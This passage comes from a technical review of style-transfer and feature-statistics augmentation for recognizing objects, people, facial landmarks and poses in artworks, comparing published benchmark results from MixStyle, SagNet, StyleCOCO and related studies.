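With random partners, the average rose by 0.8 points, entirely because of clip art. Accuracy on the art domain did not improve, and it fell by 1.6 points when partners came from another domain. Picture-level stylization had also helped far more on clip art than on art. MixStyle's seven-point gain on the paintings in PACS evidently predicts its effect on another collection of art poorly.

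The module helped more when labels were scarce, at least on PACS. Accuracy on unseen paintings rose from 63.1% to 71.1% with ten labelled images per class from each training domain, and from 56.7% to 62.0% with five. On the art domain of Office-Home, the changes were −0.3 and +0.8 points, respectively.

Zhou and colleagues then used the unlabelled training images too. Their network predicts a label for each one, keeps only the high-confidence predictions, and mixes the statistics of labelled and unlabelled images. StyleMatch also predicts labels but restyles whole pictures, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two kinds of style change. With ten labels per class, mixing inside the network scored higher than StyleMatch on paintings (83.9% against 79.4%) but lower on sketches (73.1% against 78.4%). The order was the same on both domains with five labels per class. The methods differ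 in other ways, including the kind of final classifier, but this is the second comparison in which restyled pictures did better on sketches.

In a third experiment the unlabelled images came from the test domain itself, as in the work of Thomas and Kovashka. FixMatch, the label-guessing method that MixStyle builds on, scored 90.7% on paintings by itself and 90.8% with MixStyle added. On sketches, MixStyle raised the score from 80.2% to 88.9%. These results suggest that mixing styles adds little on paintings when the network can learn directly from a large stock of unlabelled ones.

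### Permuted AdaIN and the cost on ImageNet photographs

*Permuted AdaIN* (Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf, 2020), which came out shortly before MixStyle, gives each image the full mean and spread of another image in the batch, with no blending weight. The swap can happen after any convolutional layer, including the late ones, but with only a 1% chance at each. In a network with about 50 such layers, roughly four batches in ten go through at least one swap. The low rate probably explains why swaps in late layers did not do the damage that Zhou and colleagues saw.

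Their main experiment was on ImageNet itself, so it measures clean accuracy:

| Network | Ordinary training | Permuted AdaIN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.1% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.13% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.31% | 79.13% |

Here, changing the style statistics improved accuracy on ordinary photographs, whereas StyleAugment's restyled pictures had lowered it. ResNet-50 gained 0.6 points, the same as Geirhos and colleagues reported for Shape-ResNet, but the evidence is better because the plain network trained on the same schedule of 300 passes. Nuriel and colleagues give only one score per network, with no measure of variation between runs. Still, all three networks improved, as did five others on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes.

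Accuracy rose as the chance of a swap increased to 1%, then fell, dropping well below 75% when the chance exceeded 10%. MixStyle mixes styles half the time, though in only two or three places in the network, so these results don't guarantee that it would maintain accuracy on ImageNet at its usual setting.

Nuriel and colleagues also disagree with the usual account of why such methods work. They argue that swapping statistics weakens a network's reliance on global properties of an image, such as brightness, contrast and overall colour, but not its reliance on texture. To show this, they swapped the statistics of two pictures inside a network that compresses and rebuilds images. The rebuilt picture took on the colours and general look of the other but kept its own fine detail. The slower method of Gatys and colleagues replaced the fine detail too.

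They then froze each trained network, fitted a new last layer to name 64 kinds of surface, and measured its accuracy. Accuracy was highest at the same 1% rate that was best for naming objects. Shape-ResNet scored 88.7% on this test, slightly less than the standard network's 89.2%. A half-point difference is weak evidence, but the rebuilt pictures are easy to interpret and suggest an explanation for the sketch results. Exchanging statistics inside a classifier may imitate a change of palette and lighting more than a change of brushwork. That would prepare a network better for paintings, which have shading and colour like photographs, than for sketches, which lack both. This would not explain the flat result on Office-Home art.

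### SagNet

MixStyle and permuted AdaIN only disturb the style statistics. SagNet, introduced in *Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2019), also penalizes a network for keeping useful information in them. It splits the classifier after its first few blocks and attaches two separate branches to the early part, the feature extractor.

The first continuation learns to name objects from features with mixed statistics, much as in MixStyle, except that the mixing weight is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The second continuation gets the opposite mixture, an image's own statistics with another image's layout. Suppose again that the image has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1 in some channel, and that the partner's activations are 7 and 3. Normalizing the partner's activations gives 1 and −1, and applying the image's statistics turns these into 3 and 1. The channel is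 therefore strong in the same places as the partner's, and only its overall level comes from the image.

The second continuation learns to predict the class of the image that supplied the statistics. If it succeeds, the statistics contain information about the class. Training then adjusts the feature extractor until the second continuation assigns equal probability to every class. At test time only the extractor and the first continuation remain, so the network is no larger than the original.

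Nam and colleagues trained a version of ResNet-18 on about 213,000 photographs of 16 everyday classes and tested it on the cue-conflict images. It followed shape more often and texture less often than a plain ResNet-18, and a stronger penalty increased both differences. The features for the photographs and the cue-conflict images also became harder to tell apart. Nam and colleagues take this as evidence that a shape-biased network transfers better between domains. But the cue-conflict images were made by style transfer, so the second domain is synthetic. Nam and colleagues also note that a stronger penalty makes training harder and doesn't always improve final accuracy.

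This is compatible with what Nuriel and colleagues found about texture. Nam and colleagues tested which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, while Nuriel and colleagues tested whether its features still contain texture information. As Somavarapu and colleagues found with their restyled images, a network can stop following texture and still encode it.

### Other ways to change the statistics

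Two later methods generate the new statistics differently. *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) reviews them alongside MixStyle. One of them, DSU, treats each channel's mean and spread as normally distributed and samples new values for them. The sampled values can fall outside the range of the batch, whereas MixStyle always produces a style between those of two images in the batch.

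A mean and a spread may not be enough to describe a style, since two channels can agree on both and still have quite different values. EFDMix therefore sorts the activations of both images and matches them rank by rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 1, 3 and 8 in the image and 4, 4 and 10 in its partner. AdaIN would produce about 3.1, 5.0 and 9.8, which have the partner's mean and spread. Exact matching gives the partner's own values, 4, 4 and 10, in the order set by the image. With a weight of 0.75 on the image, EFDMix blends the values at each rank and gives 1.75, 3.25 and 8.5. A third variant, CSU, perturbs the statistics in a way that accounts for how channels vary together, which a Gram matrix records and AdaIN does not use.

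All of these methods compute their statistics over the whole feature map and apply one strength to the whole image. *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation* argues that this assumes a single dominant style per picture. It deals with aerial photographs that show several kinds of land at once, and proposes computing separate statistics for each kind. The objection also applies to art, because AdaIN can't finish one part of a picture more carefully than another.

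### Re-tests under one tuning protocol

The comparisons so far come mostly from the people who proposed the methods, and each group chose its own training settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to standardize these choices. It fixes the data splits, uses the same search over settings for every method, and chooses the final network using held-out images from the training domains, not the test domain. Under those rules, ordinary training did about as well as the specialized methods or better.

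In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) re-tested MixStyle this way with ResNet-50. To save computing time, they cut the search from about 4,142 training runs per method to 396, and they re-ran ordinary training under the same reduced search. Besides PACS and Office-Home, they used DomainNet, which has 586,575 images of 345 classes in six domains. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Unseen domain | Ordinary training | MixStyle | Change |
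|---|---|---|---|
| PACS art paintings | 85.7% | 86.8% | +1.1 |
| PACS cartoons | 77.1% | 79.0% | +1.9 |
| PACS sketches | 76.6% | 78.5% | +1.9 |
| PACS photos | 97.4% | 96.6% | −0.8 |
| Office-Home art | 63.1% | 51.1% | −12.0 |
| Office-Home clip art | 51.9% | 53.2% | +1.3 |
| Office-Home product pictures | 77.2% | 68.2% | −9.0 |
| Office-Home real-world photographs | 78.1% | 69.2% | −8.9 |
| DomainNet paintings | 50.1% | 37.0% | −13.1 |
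| DomainNet clip art | 63.0% | 51.9% | −11.1 |
| DomainNet sketches | 52.0% | 43.4% | −8.6 |
| DomainNet photographs | 63.7% | 46.1% | −17.6 |

On PACS, MixStyle still raised average accuracy from 84.2% to 85.2%, compared with the gain of 3.3 to 4.2 points that Zhou and colleagues reported for the smaller ResNet-18. Even this one-point gain is doubtful, because ordinary training averaged 85.5% in DomainBed's original run, so two runs of the same method under similar rules differ by more than the gain from MixStyle.

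On Office-Home and DomainNet, MixStyle made results much worse instead of better. On DomainNet's painting domain, the largest test of unseen paintings in these three datasets, scores were 13 points lower with MixStyle than without it. The drop on photographs was even larger.

The settings probably explain part of the 12-point loss on Office-Home art. Cha and colleagues tuned MixStyle's own settings only on PACS and used them on every dataset, placing the module after three blocks and choosing partner images from another domain. Zhou and colleagues, who designed MixStyle, had used two blocks on Office-Home and did better there with random partners. But even their best version gained nothing on Office-Home art. A user who wants to recognize an unfamiliar kind of art also has no test images to show that two blocks work better than three.

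The number of classes may also matter. With seven classes, a network needs little information from colour and contrast, so mixing them away does no harm. Colour and contrast may help to separate classes with similar outlines when there are 65 or 345 of them, as Brochu suggested for dishes of food. No experiment here isolates the effect of the number of classes, since the datasets also differ in size and in how far apart their domains are.

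SagNet did better. In the DomainBed results that Cha and colleagues reproduce, it averaged 86.3% on PACS against 85.5% for ordinary training, and 68.1% on Office-Home against 66.5%, gaining 2.1 points on Office-Home art. On DomainNet it averaged slightly less than ordinary training, 40.3% against 40.9%, and lost 1.4 points on the paintings. *CycleMix* (2024), which uses the DomainBed code with ResNet-50, lists SagNet at 84.4% on PACS. It lists ordinary training at 84.8%, although the four scores in that row average only 83.5%. Either way, SagNet is within about a point of ordinary training. For permuted AdaIN, the only result is the PACS average of 85.4% that its designers reported, which falls between the two results for ordinary training.

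Mixup did no better under the stricter rules than in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. On PACS, Cha and colleagues measured 97.3% accuracy with Mixup on new images from the training domains, against 96.6% for ordinary training. On unseen domains, Mixup reached 84.8% against 85.3%, so an augmentation can improve a classifier on familiar kinds of picture without improving it on unfamiliar ones.

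Cha and colleagues' own method, SWAD, averages the network's weights and does not alter style. It averages the weights from every training step between the point when the error on held-out images stops improving and the point when that error begins to rise. The averaged network is meant to sit in the middle of a broad region of good solutions, where a change in the images does less harm. Compared with ordinary training, SWAD gained 3.6 points on PACS paintings, 3.0 on Office-Home art and 3.4 on DomainNet paintings.

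SWAD's designers had reason to favour it, but it also improved on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It raised accuracy on photographs from 76.5% to 77.0% and on ImageNet-R from 36.7% to 38.8%. Joint training on SIN and photographs had raised accuracy on ImageNet-R more, but had lowered it on photographs.

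## Detecting people in paintings after training on stylized photographs

The tests of style mixing used pictures with one main object, and the network only had to name it. A museum that wants to search its paintings for figures also has to locate each figure. A detector learns to do this from pictures in which someone has drawn a box around every person, and few artworks have such boxes. People-Art, the main collection that includes them, has 1,627 training images, and only 521 of those contain people.

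Style transfer helps with this shortage because it keeps the layout of a photograph, so a box around a person still fits after repainting. Anyone with labelled photographs can therefore make labelled imitation paintings without drawing new boxes.

### StyleCOCO and the People-Art test

In *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer*, Kadish, Risi and Løvlie (2021) first used the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on SIN as a detector's backbone, the part that turns a picture into features. This gave no significant improvement over a backbone trained on ordinary photographs, so they applied style transfer to the detector's own training pictures instead.

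StyleCOCO is made from COCO, a collection of 123,287 everyday photographs with a box around each labelled object. It uses only the photographs that contain people, each restyled once using AdaIN at full strength and styles from Painter by Numbers. It has 58,672 training images with 239,845 labelled people, about 180 times as many people as the training part of People-Art.

Kadish and colleagues used a Faster R-CNN detector, which proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. The backbone was a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet photographs. They froze three of the backbone's five groups of layers and trained the rest of the detector on StyleCOCO, using none of People-Art's training images. They then tested it on People-Art's 1,617 test images, which contain 1,083 labelled people.

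The usual score for such a test is average precision (AP), which needs a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The rule divides the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share by the total area they cover together. Under the 50% rule, a prediction counts if the result is at least one half. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one lies 30 pixels to the side of the other, they share 7,000 of 13,000 pixels, or 54%, and the prediction counts. With a shift of 40 pixels, the overlap is 43% and the prediction doesn't count.

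The detector also gives each box a confidence. Scoring goes through the boxes from most to least confident and, at each newly found person, records the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. Suppose there are four labelled people and the detector returns four boxes, of which only the third is wrong. The precision is 1 at each of the first two people found and 0.75 at the third. The fourth person is never found and adds 0, so the average is about 0.69. AP50 applies the 50% rule, and AP75 requires an overlap of 75%, which would allow a shift of only 14 pixels in the example above. Plain AP averages the scores over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

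The StyleCOCO detector reached an AP50 of 0.68, an AP75 of 0.33 and an AP of 0.36. It often found the right person but drew a loose box. Westlake and colleagues had reached the best earlier AP50, 0.58, by training on People-Art itself. Kadish and colleagues note that the best detector in the COCO competition scored 0.85 on people in photographs, while also detecting 79 other kinds of object.

They also trained seven detectors on different numbers of stylized images, from 1,000 to the full 58,672. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 10,000 images and slowly after that, and every detector trained on more than 4,000 beat the previous best result. Between 32,000 and 58,672 images, AP50 fell by 0.4 points while AP75 rose by 2.0, so the last images improved the fit of the boxes rather than the number of people found. These results don't isolate the effect of style, because each extra image adds labelled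 people as well as another painted texture. A detector trained on plain photographs would probably also have improved with more images.

### The same detector with and without stylization

The ten-point lead over earlier work reflects several differences between the studies. Westlake and colleagues used an older detector (Fast R-CNN) with an older backbone and trained it on far fewer labelled people. Detector design alone can change the score by several points. *Poses of People in Art* (2023) compared detectors that were all trained on COCO and then on People-Art, and two newer designs beat the R-CNN family by 1.7 to 4.8 points of AP. Kadish and colleagues don't report results for their own Faster R-CNN trained on the same photographs without repainting, which would isolate the effect of style transfer.

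*Semi-supervised Human Pose Estimation in Art-historical Images* (Springstein and Althaus, 2022) later provided a control of this kind for a different detector, a Detection Transformer (DETR) already trained on COCO. Springstein and Althaus trained it further to find people, using plain COCO photographs, a half-stylized set or a fully stylized set, and tested each version on People-Art. They made two stylized versions of every photograph, using a newer algorithm than AdaIN but styles from the same collection of paintings.

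| Further training | AP50 | AP75 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photographs | 0.511 | 0.318 | 0.312 |
| Half stylized | 0.611 | 0.387 | 0.369 |
| Fully stylized | 0.626 | 0.392 | 0.373 |
| People-Art's own training images | 0.728 | 0.435 | 0.428 |

Stylization raised AP50 by 11.5 points when the detector, starting weights and training schedule were held constant. This is the best evidence that repainted photographs help a network find people in real artworks. If stylization helped the Faster R-CNN of Kadish and colleagues as much, the same network trained on plain photographs would have scored about 0.57, level with the earlier best. That estimate is rough because the detectors and stylization algorithms differ, and because Springstein and Althaus also used larger reproductions of the People-Art images and added pictures of mammals that detectors often mistake for people.

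Training on stylized photographs closed just over half of the performance gap between training on photographs and training on real art. Thomas and Kovashka closed only a fifth of the corresponding gap when classifying objects in PACS paintings. The difference may be because recognition transfers from photographs to paintings more easily for people than for giraffes or guitars, or because Springstein and Althaus had more data, with over half a million boxes on stylized images.

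They also tried adding unlabelled art. A slowly updated copy of the detector labels artworks from a pool of 318,869 images, and the detector trains on the labels that the copy is confident about. With plain photographs as the labelled images, this raised AP50 from 0.511 to 0.597, somewhat less than stylization did. Using both gave 0.633, less than a point above stylization alone, so the two methods seem to supply much the same information.

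Springstein and Althaus ran the same comparison on PoPArt, their own collection of artworks with labelled poses. Full stylization raised AP50 from 0.304 to 0.354, less than half the gain on People-Art. But PoPArt has boxes for at most four figures per picture, so a detector loses points for correctly finding a fifth figure. The low scores and the small gain may partly come from this limit.

A more recent result suggests that stylized training is less necessary for finding people. *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing* (2024) used GLIP, a ready-made detector that matches regions of a picture to words, so users can search for any object by name. Given only the word "person", GLIP reached an AP of 0.56 on People-Art, compared with 0.36 for the StyleCOCO detector and 0.428 for the DETR trained on People-Art. As with web-trained models on ImageNet-R, GLIP's score may partly reflect art in its training data.

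### Figures that the detector missed

Kadish and colleagues also looked at individual pictures to see where their detector failed. It missed highly abstract figures and a stick figure. In crowded scenes it overlooked some people and placed some boxes almost at random, and it had trouble with people partly hidden behind others. It drew separate boxes around the head, the lower body and the whole of one faint figure with white space in the middle of the body. It also found a few people whom the human annotators had missed, and these detections count as errors in the score.

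They attribute the failures on abstract figures to a known limit of style transfer, which changes colour and texture but hardly changes shape. The detector therefore trained only on figures with the proportions of photographed people.

This explanation fits the examples, but the researchers chose only a handful of pictures, and the paper doesn't break the score down by style or degree of abstraction. Crowded scenes may be difficult for a simpler reason. They usually contain many small figures, which are hard to detect in paintings whatever the training images are. In Springstein and Althaus's results, the AP for small figures was below 0.03 with or without stylization and only 0.07 after training on real art, while the AP for large figures rose from 0.33 to 0.40 with stylization.

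The detector also did poorly on *At the Shore* by the Japanese artist Kiyokata Kaburagi. Kadish and colleagues suspect a bias in the styles, because Painter by Numbers draws mainly on WikiArt, an online encyclopedia that seems to over-represent artists from North America and Europe. One picture is not enough to confirm this. Springstein and Althaus mention another difficulty with Japanese ukiyo-e prints. Flowing robes hide the joints so well that even human annotators struggle to place them, and a wider choice of styles would not solve that.

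### Portraits, and a method that also changes geometry

Other tasks also reuse labels from photographs. Semantic segmentation requires labeling every pixel, which takes even more work than drawing boxes. In *Improving semantic segmentation of fine art images*, Heitzinger and Stork (2022) applied the styles of paintings from several centuries to modern photographs, then trained a network on them to segment human figures in real paintings. They report great improvement on difficult works, both by eye and by measurement.

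None of these methods changes the shapes in a photograph. Yaniv, Newman and Shamir (2019), in *The Face of Art*, did so for portraits. Their task was to locate 68 facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth and points along the jaw. They took 3,148 labelled photographs of faces and altered them in two steps:

1. They made nine stylized copies of each photograph with the slow algorithm of Gatys and colleagues, taking styles from paintings that weren't portraits and weren't by any artist in the test set.
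2. During training, they moved and resized the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw independently and at random, then warped the picture smoothly to match.

According to their supplement, Yaniv and colleagues scaled the eyes by a factor of 0.8 to 1.5 and the jaw by 0.6 to 1.2. The landmarks move with the features, so the labels stay correct. Scaling the eyes by nearly 1.5 and the jaw by nearly 0.6 produces huge eyes in a small face, which is roughly how they describe Margaret Keane's portraits.

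The test set has 160 portraits, ten by each of 16 artists, including Modigliani, Picasso and Lichtenstein. The error is the average distance between predicted and true landmarks, as a percentage of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. The original landmark detector, trained on photographs, had an error of 5.21%. The version trained on altered photographs had an error of 4.81%, and the number of portraits on which it failed dropped from 21 to 13.

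The new training helped much more on artificial portraits than on real ones. When Yaniv and colleagues applied the same alterations to a standard set of test photographs, the error fell from 8.46% to 5.36%, a 37% reduction, compared with 8% on the real portraits. As with SIN and ImageNet-R, results on synthetic images greatly overstate the gain on art, even though this synthetic test included changes of geometry. The artificial portraits also seem to have been harder than the real ones for the photo-trained detector, so the random alterations may go further than most of the 16 artists did.

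A second change helped almost as much on the real portraits. The original detector corrects its first guess by pulling all 68 points towards the layout of a typical photographed face. On a Modigliani portrait, this moves correct points to the wrong places. Yaniv and colleagues instead corrected each feature separately, which lowered the error from 4.81% to 4.52% and left ten failures. Restyling the training images therefore doesn't remove all of a network's assumptions about shape, because some can be built into its later processing.

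Yaniv and colleagues also trained the network with each kind of alteration alone. Stylization alone lowered the error, warping alone raised it, and using both gave the best result. They reason that a network faced with unfamiliar textures does better when it can rely on features being in their usual places, and warping moves them, but that a network trained on many textures can also learn that faces vary in shape. This supports the complaint of Kadish and colleagues that style transfer leaves shapes unchanged, but it also means that warped photographs can't replace stylized ones.

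On caricatures, where exaggerated shape matters most, the full method had an error of 10.34%, compared with 13.23% for the original detector. The full method uses both the altered photographs and the feature-by-feature correction, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Its error on caricatures is also about twice its error on the 160 portraits, so large distortions remain difficult.

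*ArtFacePoints* (Sindel, Maier and Christlein, 2022) later applied both style transfer and warping to larger pictures. It used AdaIN and CycleGAN, which learns to turn photographs into artworks from a collection of each, without matched pairs. CycleGAN's imitation paintings had the fine cracks of old paint, and its imitation prints had shading made of tiny lines. The pictures were then warped as in Yaniv and colleagues' work.

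They used the set to further train HR-Net, an existing landmark network. On pictures 1,024 pixels square, its average error fell from 22.3 to 20.0 pixels on paintings and from 35.9 to 27.8 on prints. However, the training set also included 320 real paintings and prints, so the improvement can't be attributed to stylization alone. The test had only 40 works of each kind, and the error varied by about 7 pixels around the average across paintings, so the 2-pixel gain there is uncertain. An older method based on decision trees became much worse when retrained on the same set, with its error on prints rising from 43 to 109 pixels. The benefit of stylized images therefore depends on the method trained on them.

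### Body poses on Greek vases

*Enhancing Human Pose Estimation in Ancient Vase Paintings* (Madhu, Villar-Corrales and colleagues, 2020) reports that stylized training had opposite effects on two related tasks. The researchers wanted to find figures on Greek vases of the sixth and fifth centuries BCE and locate their joints, so that archaeologists could search for recurring scenes such as a pursuit or the leading of a bride. In their system, a Faster R-CNN draws a box around each person, then a second network locates the joints inside it.

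They restyled the COCO photographs of people with AdaIN, taking the styles from vases. The table shows one version, which took its styles from 100 vases outside the test collection and applied them at half strength. All scores are average precision out of 100. For poses, the score depends on how close the predicted joints are to the labelled ones rather than on box overlap.

| Test images | Detection, photo-trained | Detection, stylized training | Pose, photo-trained | Pose, stylized training |
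|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 39.4 | 37.5 | 76.5 | 73.4 |
| Stylized photographs | 24.2 | 33.4 | 46.2 | 54.4 |
| Real vases | 10.4 | 7.6 | 24.7 | 29.7 |

The pose network and the detector both improved by 8 to 9 points on stylized photographs. On real vases, the pose network kept a good part of its gain, but the detector became worse than before. Madhu and colleagues tried four versions, using two sets of styles at either half or random strength. In all four, pose scores on vases rose to between 29.7 and 32.3, and detection scores fell to between 6.5 and 8.2.

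Madhu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may arise because the two networks have different tasks. The pose network receives a box that already contains a person and has to find joints such as elbows. Stylization prepares it to do this in unfamiliar textures. The detector has to separate figures from their surroundings, and a stylized photograph of a street or kitchen looks nothing like the plain background of a vase painting. This explanation is consistent with the gain on People-Art, since many paintings have backgrounds much like those in photographs. No experiment has tested it.

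When training gave more weight to errors on images that style transfer had distorted more, the detector's score rose back to 11.2, just above the photo-trained score. The same change did not improve the results for poses.

Pose scores were only 0.9 to 1.4 points higher with styles from the labelled vase collection than with styles from the 100 other vases. So most of the network's improvement came from the styles of vase painting in general, and a little more came from the styles of the particular vases it was tested on. Kadish and colleagues had suggested the same step for People-Art, using unlabelled pictures from the target collection as styles.

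Fine-tuning on about 1,400 labelled figures from real vases raised the pose score to 65.6, far above any stylized version, and stylized training beforehand added another 1.0 to 1.6 points. For detection, fine-tuning on real vases gave 49.4, but stylized training beforehand lowered this to between 43.0 and 44.3. When labelled art is available, stylized training beforehand therefore helps only slightly at best.

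Springstein and Althaus found a similar ranking of training sets for pose estimation on PoPArt, whose pictures cover 22 styles. Average precision was 0.229 after training on plain photographs, 0.266 after training on fully stylized ones, and 0.484 after training on PoPArt itself. Each model located joints inside boxes from its own detector, so the 3.7-point gain from stylization includes the detector's improvement.

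### The cost on ordinary photographs

Kadish and colleagues don't report how well the StyleCOCO detector finds people in photographs, but an earlier experiment with almost the same recipe gives a rough idea of how much accuracy it probably loses. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) trained a Faster R-CNN on photographs, on full-strength AdaIN versions of them, or on both. They tested it on Pascal VOC, all classes of COCO, and the street scenes of Cityscapes. The "damaged" photographs have the same 15 kinds of damage as ImageNet-C. Scores are AP50 for Pascal VOC and AP for the other two, all out of 100.

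| Training images | VOC, clean | VOC, damaged | COCO, clean | COCO, damaged | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80.5 | 48.6 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 12.2 |
| Stylized only | 68.0 | 50.0 | 21.5 | 14.1 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| Both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 34.6 | 20.4 | 36.3 | 17.2 |

Training on stylized images alone lowered scores on clean photographs by 7.9 to 14.8 points. On COCO, the stylized-only detector was worse even on damaged photographs. The StyleCOCO detector also trained only on stylized images, so its score on photographs probably dropped a good deal, though perhaps less than the COCO detector's, because the StyleCOCO detector had to find one class instead of 80.

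Training on both original and stylized photographs almost removed the loss. Scores on undamaged photographs fell by 0.1 points on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes and by 1.7 on COCO, while scores on damaged photographs rose in all three collections. Detection also improved under more natural conditions. In the thickest realistic fog, AP on Cityscapes rose from 18.7 to 26.2, and a detector trained on daytime driving scenes improved from 21.5 to 22.5 at night.

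Mixed training probably keeps most of the benefit for art as well. In Springstein and Althaus's People-Art experiment, the half-stylized set gave a gain of 10.1 points, compared with 11.5 for full stylization. None of these experiments measured both effects on one detector, but together they suggest that a museum with photographs and paintings in the same catalogue should mix stylized and unstylized training images.

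Michaelis and colleagues also tested detectors that trained on ordinary photographs but had backbones pretrained on Stylized-ImageNet. On damaged COCO photographs, these detectors scored between 15.3 and 16.2, compared with 15.5 for one with a standard backbone. The differences are as small as those Kadish and colleagues saw on art. Stylized images seem to help a detector more when it trains on them directly than when only its backbone was pretrained on them.

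The pose network for Greek vases lost less on photographs, between 2.2 and 3.1 points across the four versions. Fine-tuning on real vases lowered its score on photographs much more, from 76.5 to 14.0. When stylized training came first, the score after fine-tuning ranged from 11.8 to 34.9, depending on the styles and their strength.

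## Stylized photographs compared with real paintings as training data

On People-Art and on Greek vases, training on labelled art gave far higher scores on art than training on stylized photographs did. Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?*, compared the same two kinds of training image for recognizing photographs. They tested their networks on damaged photographs and newly collected ones but not on artworks, so their results don't show which kind of image is better for naming objects in paintings. The study does measure how each kind helps or hurts recognition of photographs from a new source, which most studies of stylized training have not done.

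Lin and colleagues used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet for two tasks. The first was to identify the seven object classes of PACS, with about 1,500 photographs for training. The second was to identify the material in a patch cut from a picture, such as fabric, glass, skin or stone. For this they built Materials, a collection of 120,000 patches in ten classes, from existing sets of labelled photographs and paintings. Materials is a hard case for style transfer because recognizing a material depends heavily on texture, which stylization scrambles.

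The damaged test photographs have the 15 kinds of damage used in ImageNet-C, at five levels of severity. Lin and colleagues averaged accuracy within each of four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), then averaged the groups. For new photographs of the PACS classes, they downloaded 100 pictures per class from YFCC100M, a large public collection, and selected 50 per class by hand, 350 in all. For materials, they used the existing Flickr Material Database. Every score is the average of three training runs.

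### Photographs as a source of styles

Lin and colleagues first compared styles taken from paintings with styles taken from other photographs in the same collection. They stylized each training photograph once and trained on the originals and the copies together. They did this with three algorithms, AdaIN, ETNet and TPFR. ETNet refines a stylized picture step by step by estimating its remaining errors, and TPFR recombines the features of the photograph to match those of the style picture.

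Styles taken from photographs clearly improved accuracy on damaged photographs in both tasks. On Materials, which has tens of thousands of photographs, they worked as well as styles from paintings, and sometimes better. Lin and colleagues don't claim the two sources are equal on PACS, and they think a collection needs to be large before its own photographs can replace paintings as a source of styles. Somavarapu and colleagues had found that the source of styles mattered little on PACS, but they tested on unseen kinds of art.

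Next, Lin and colleagues restyled each photograph using only photographs of the same class, so a giraffe photograph could take its style only from another giraffe photograph. This generally reduced the gains. TPFR was the exception, probably because its decoder was trained to make stylized pictures that another network would misclassify as real paintings, so its output may look painted whatever the style picture is. Lin and colleagues conclude that a style picture must differ from the photograph it restyles but doesn't need to be art.

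The smaller gains in this experiment could come from leftover texture clues as easily as from a lack of variety. A giraffe in the style of another giraffe keeps something like giraffe hide, so its texture is still a clue to its class. SIN uses random styles to remove that clue. Lin and colleagues also measured how much each algorithm changed a picture's Gram matrices, and the size of the change did not predict the benefit. ETNet changed pictures more than AdaIN did (2.33 against 1.58 with painting styles) but improved robustness less.

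Later work supports the emphasis on variety but not the idea that paintings are unnecessary. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* reports that paintings were the best source of styles for street scenes. Restyling images with 10,000 paintings raised the average segmentation score from 23.1 to 32.5. Mixing in unaltered images, making several versions of each image and changing colours at random added only 2 more points in total.

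### Damaged photographs and newly collected ones

Lin and colleagues then compared stylized photographs with real paintings. They added SACL, a learned stylization method that trains a separate model on many paintings by each artist, whereas AdaIN copies statistics from a single painting. They gave each photograph the style of one randomly chosen artist. The table shows accuracy after adding stylized copies, real paintings, or both to the training photographs, with each added set equal in number to the photographs.

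| Training images | PACS, damaged | PACS, new | Materials, damaged | Materials, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 76.16% | 82.57% | 54.73% | 41.33% |
| With learned stylization | 87.27% | 77.43% | 62.67% | 34.54% |
| With paintings | 79.65% | 85.43% | 57.92% | 43.92% |
| With both | 87.31% | 83.52% | 61.47% | 41.50% |

On PACS, stylized copies raised accuracy on damaged photographs by 11.1 points but lowered it on new photographs by 5.1. Real paintings raised accuracy on both, by 3.5 points on damaged photographs and 2.9 on new ones. The pattern was the same on Materials, where stylization caused a larger loss on new photographs (6.8 points). AdaIN copies also lowered accuracy on new photographs, so the loss isn't specific to SACL.

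The PACS differences come from few images. The 5.1-point loss amounts to 18 of the 350 photographs, and the gain from paintings amounts to 10 photographs. Another sample of 350 might well have shifted either difference by a point or two. But the same two effects appeared on Materials with a different test set, so chance is unlikely to explain their direction.

Training on stylized copies and paintings together kept nearly all of the protection against damage. On new photographs, this network was about as accurate as the one trained only on photographs, scoring 83.52% against 82.57% on PACS and 41.50% against 41.33% on Materials. Adding paintings roughly offset the accuracy lost to stylization, but most of the gain from the paintings themselves disappeared.

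A damaged test photograph keeps the viewpoint, framing and background of the original, so testing on damaged photographs can't reveal this kind of loss. This limits what the earlier results on SIN show, because improved accuracy on damaged photographs was the strongest evidence for stylized training.

### Possible reasons for the loss on new photographs

Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to repetition. A photograph and its stylized copy show the object from the same side, at the same size and in nearly the same lighting. The network therefore trains twice as often on the viewpoints and lighting in the collection and overfits to them. Paintings show other scenes, so adding them doesn't have this effect.

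Their own notes on training don't fit this explanation well. They report that 30 passes through the data were enough to converge without overfitting on any dataset, and that training for 100 or more did not improve the results. Showing each viewpoint twice per pass for 30 passes amounts to 60 passes, well under 100. They also observe that more training images can make the loss worse, whereas ordinary overfitting usually shrinks as the number of different photographs grows.

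A modified version of the account avoids these objections. A photograph and its stylized copy share their layout but not their colours and textures, so training on both makes a network rely more on layout relative to texture. Repeating the original photograph would not have this effect. If the network has learned outlines from the viewpoints in one collection, relying more on them could then make it do worse on objects seen from other viewpoints.

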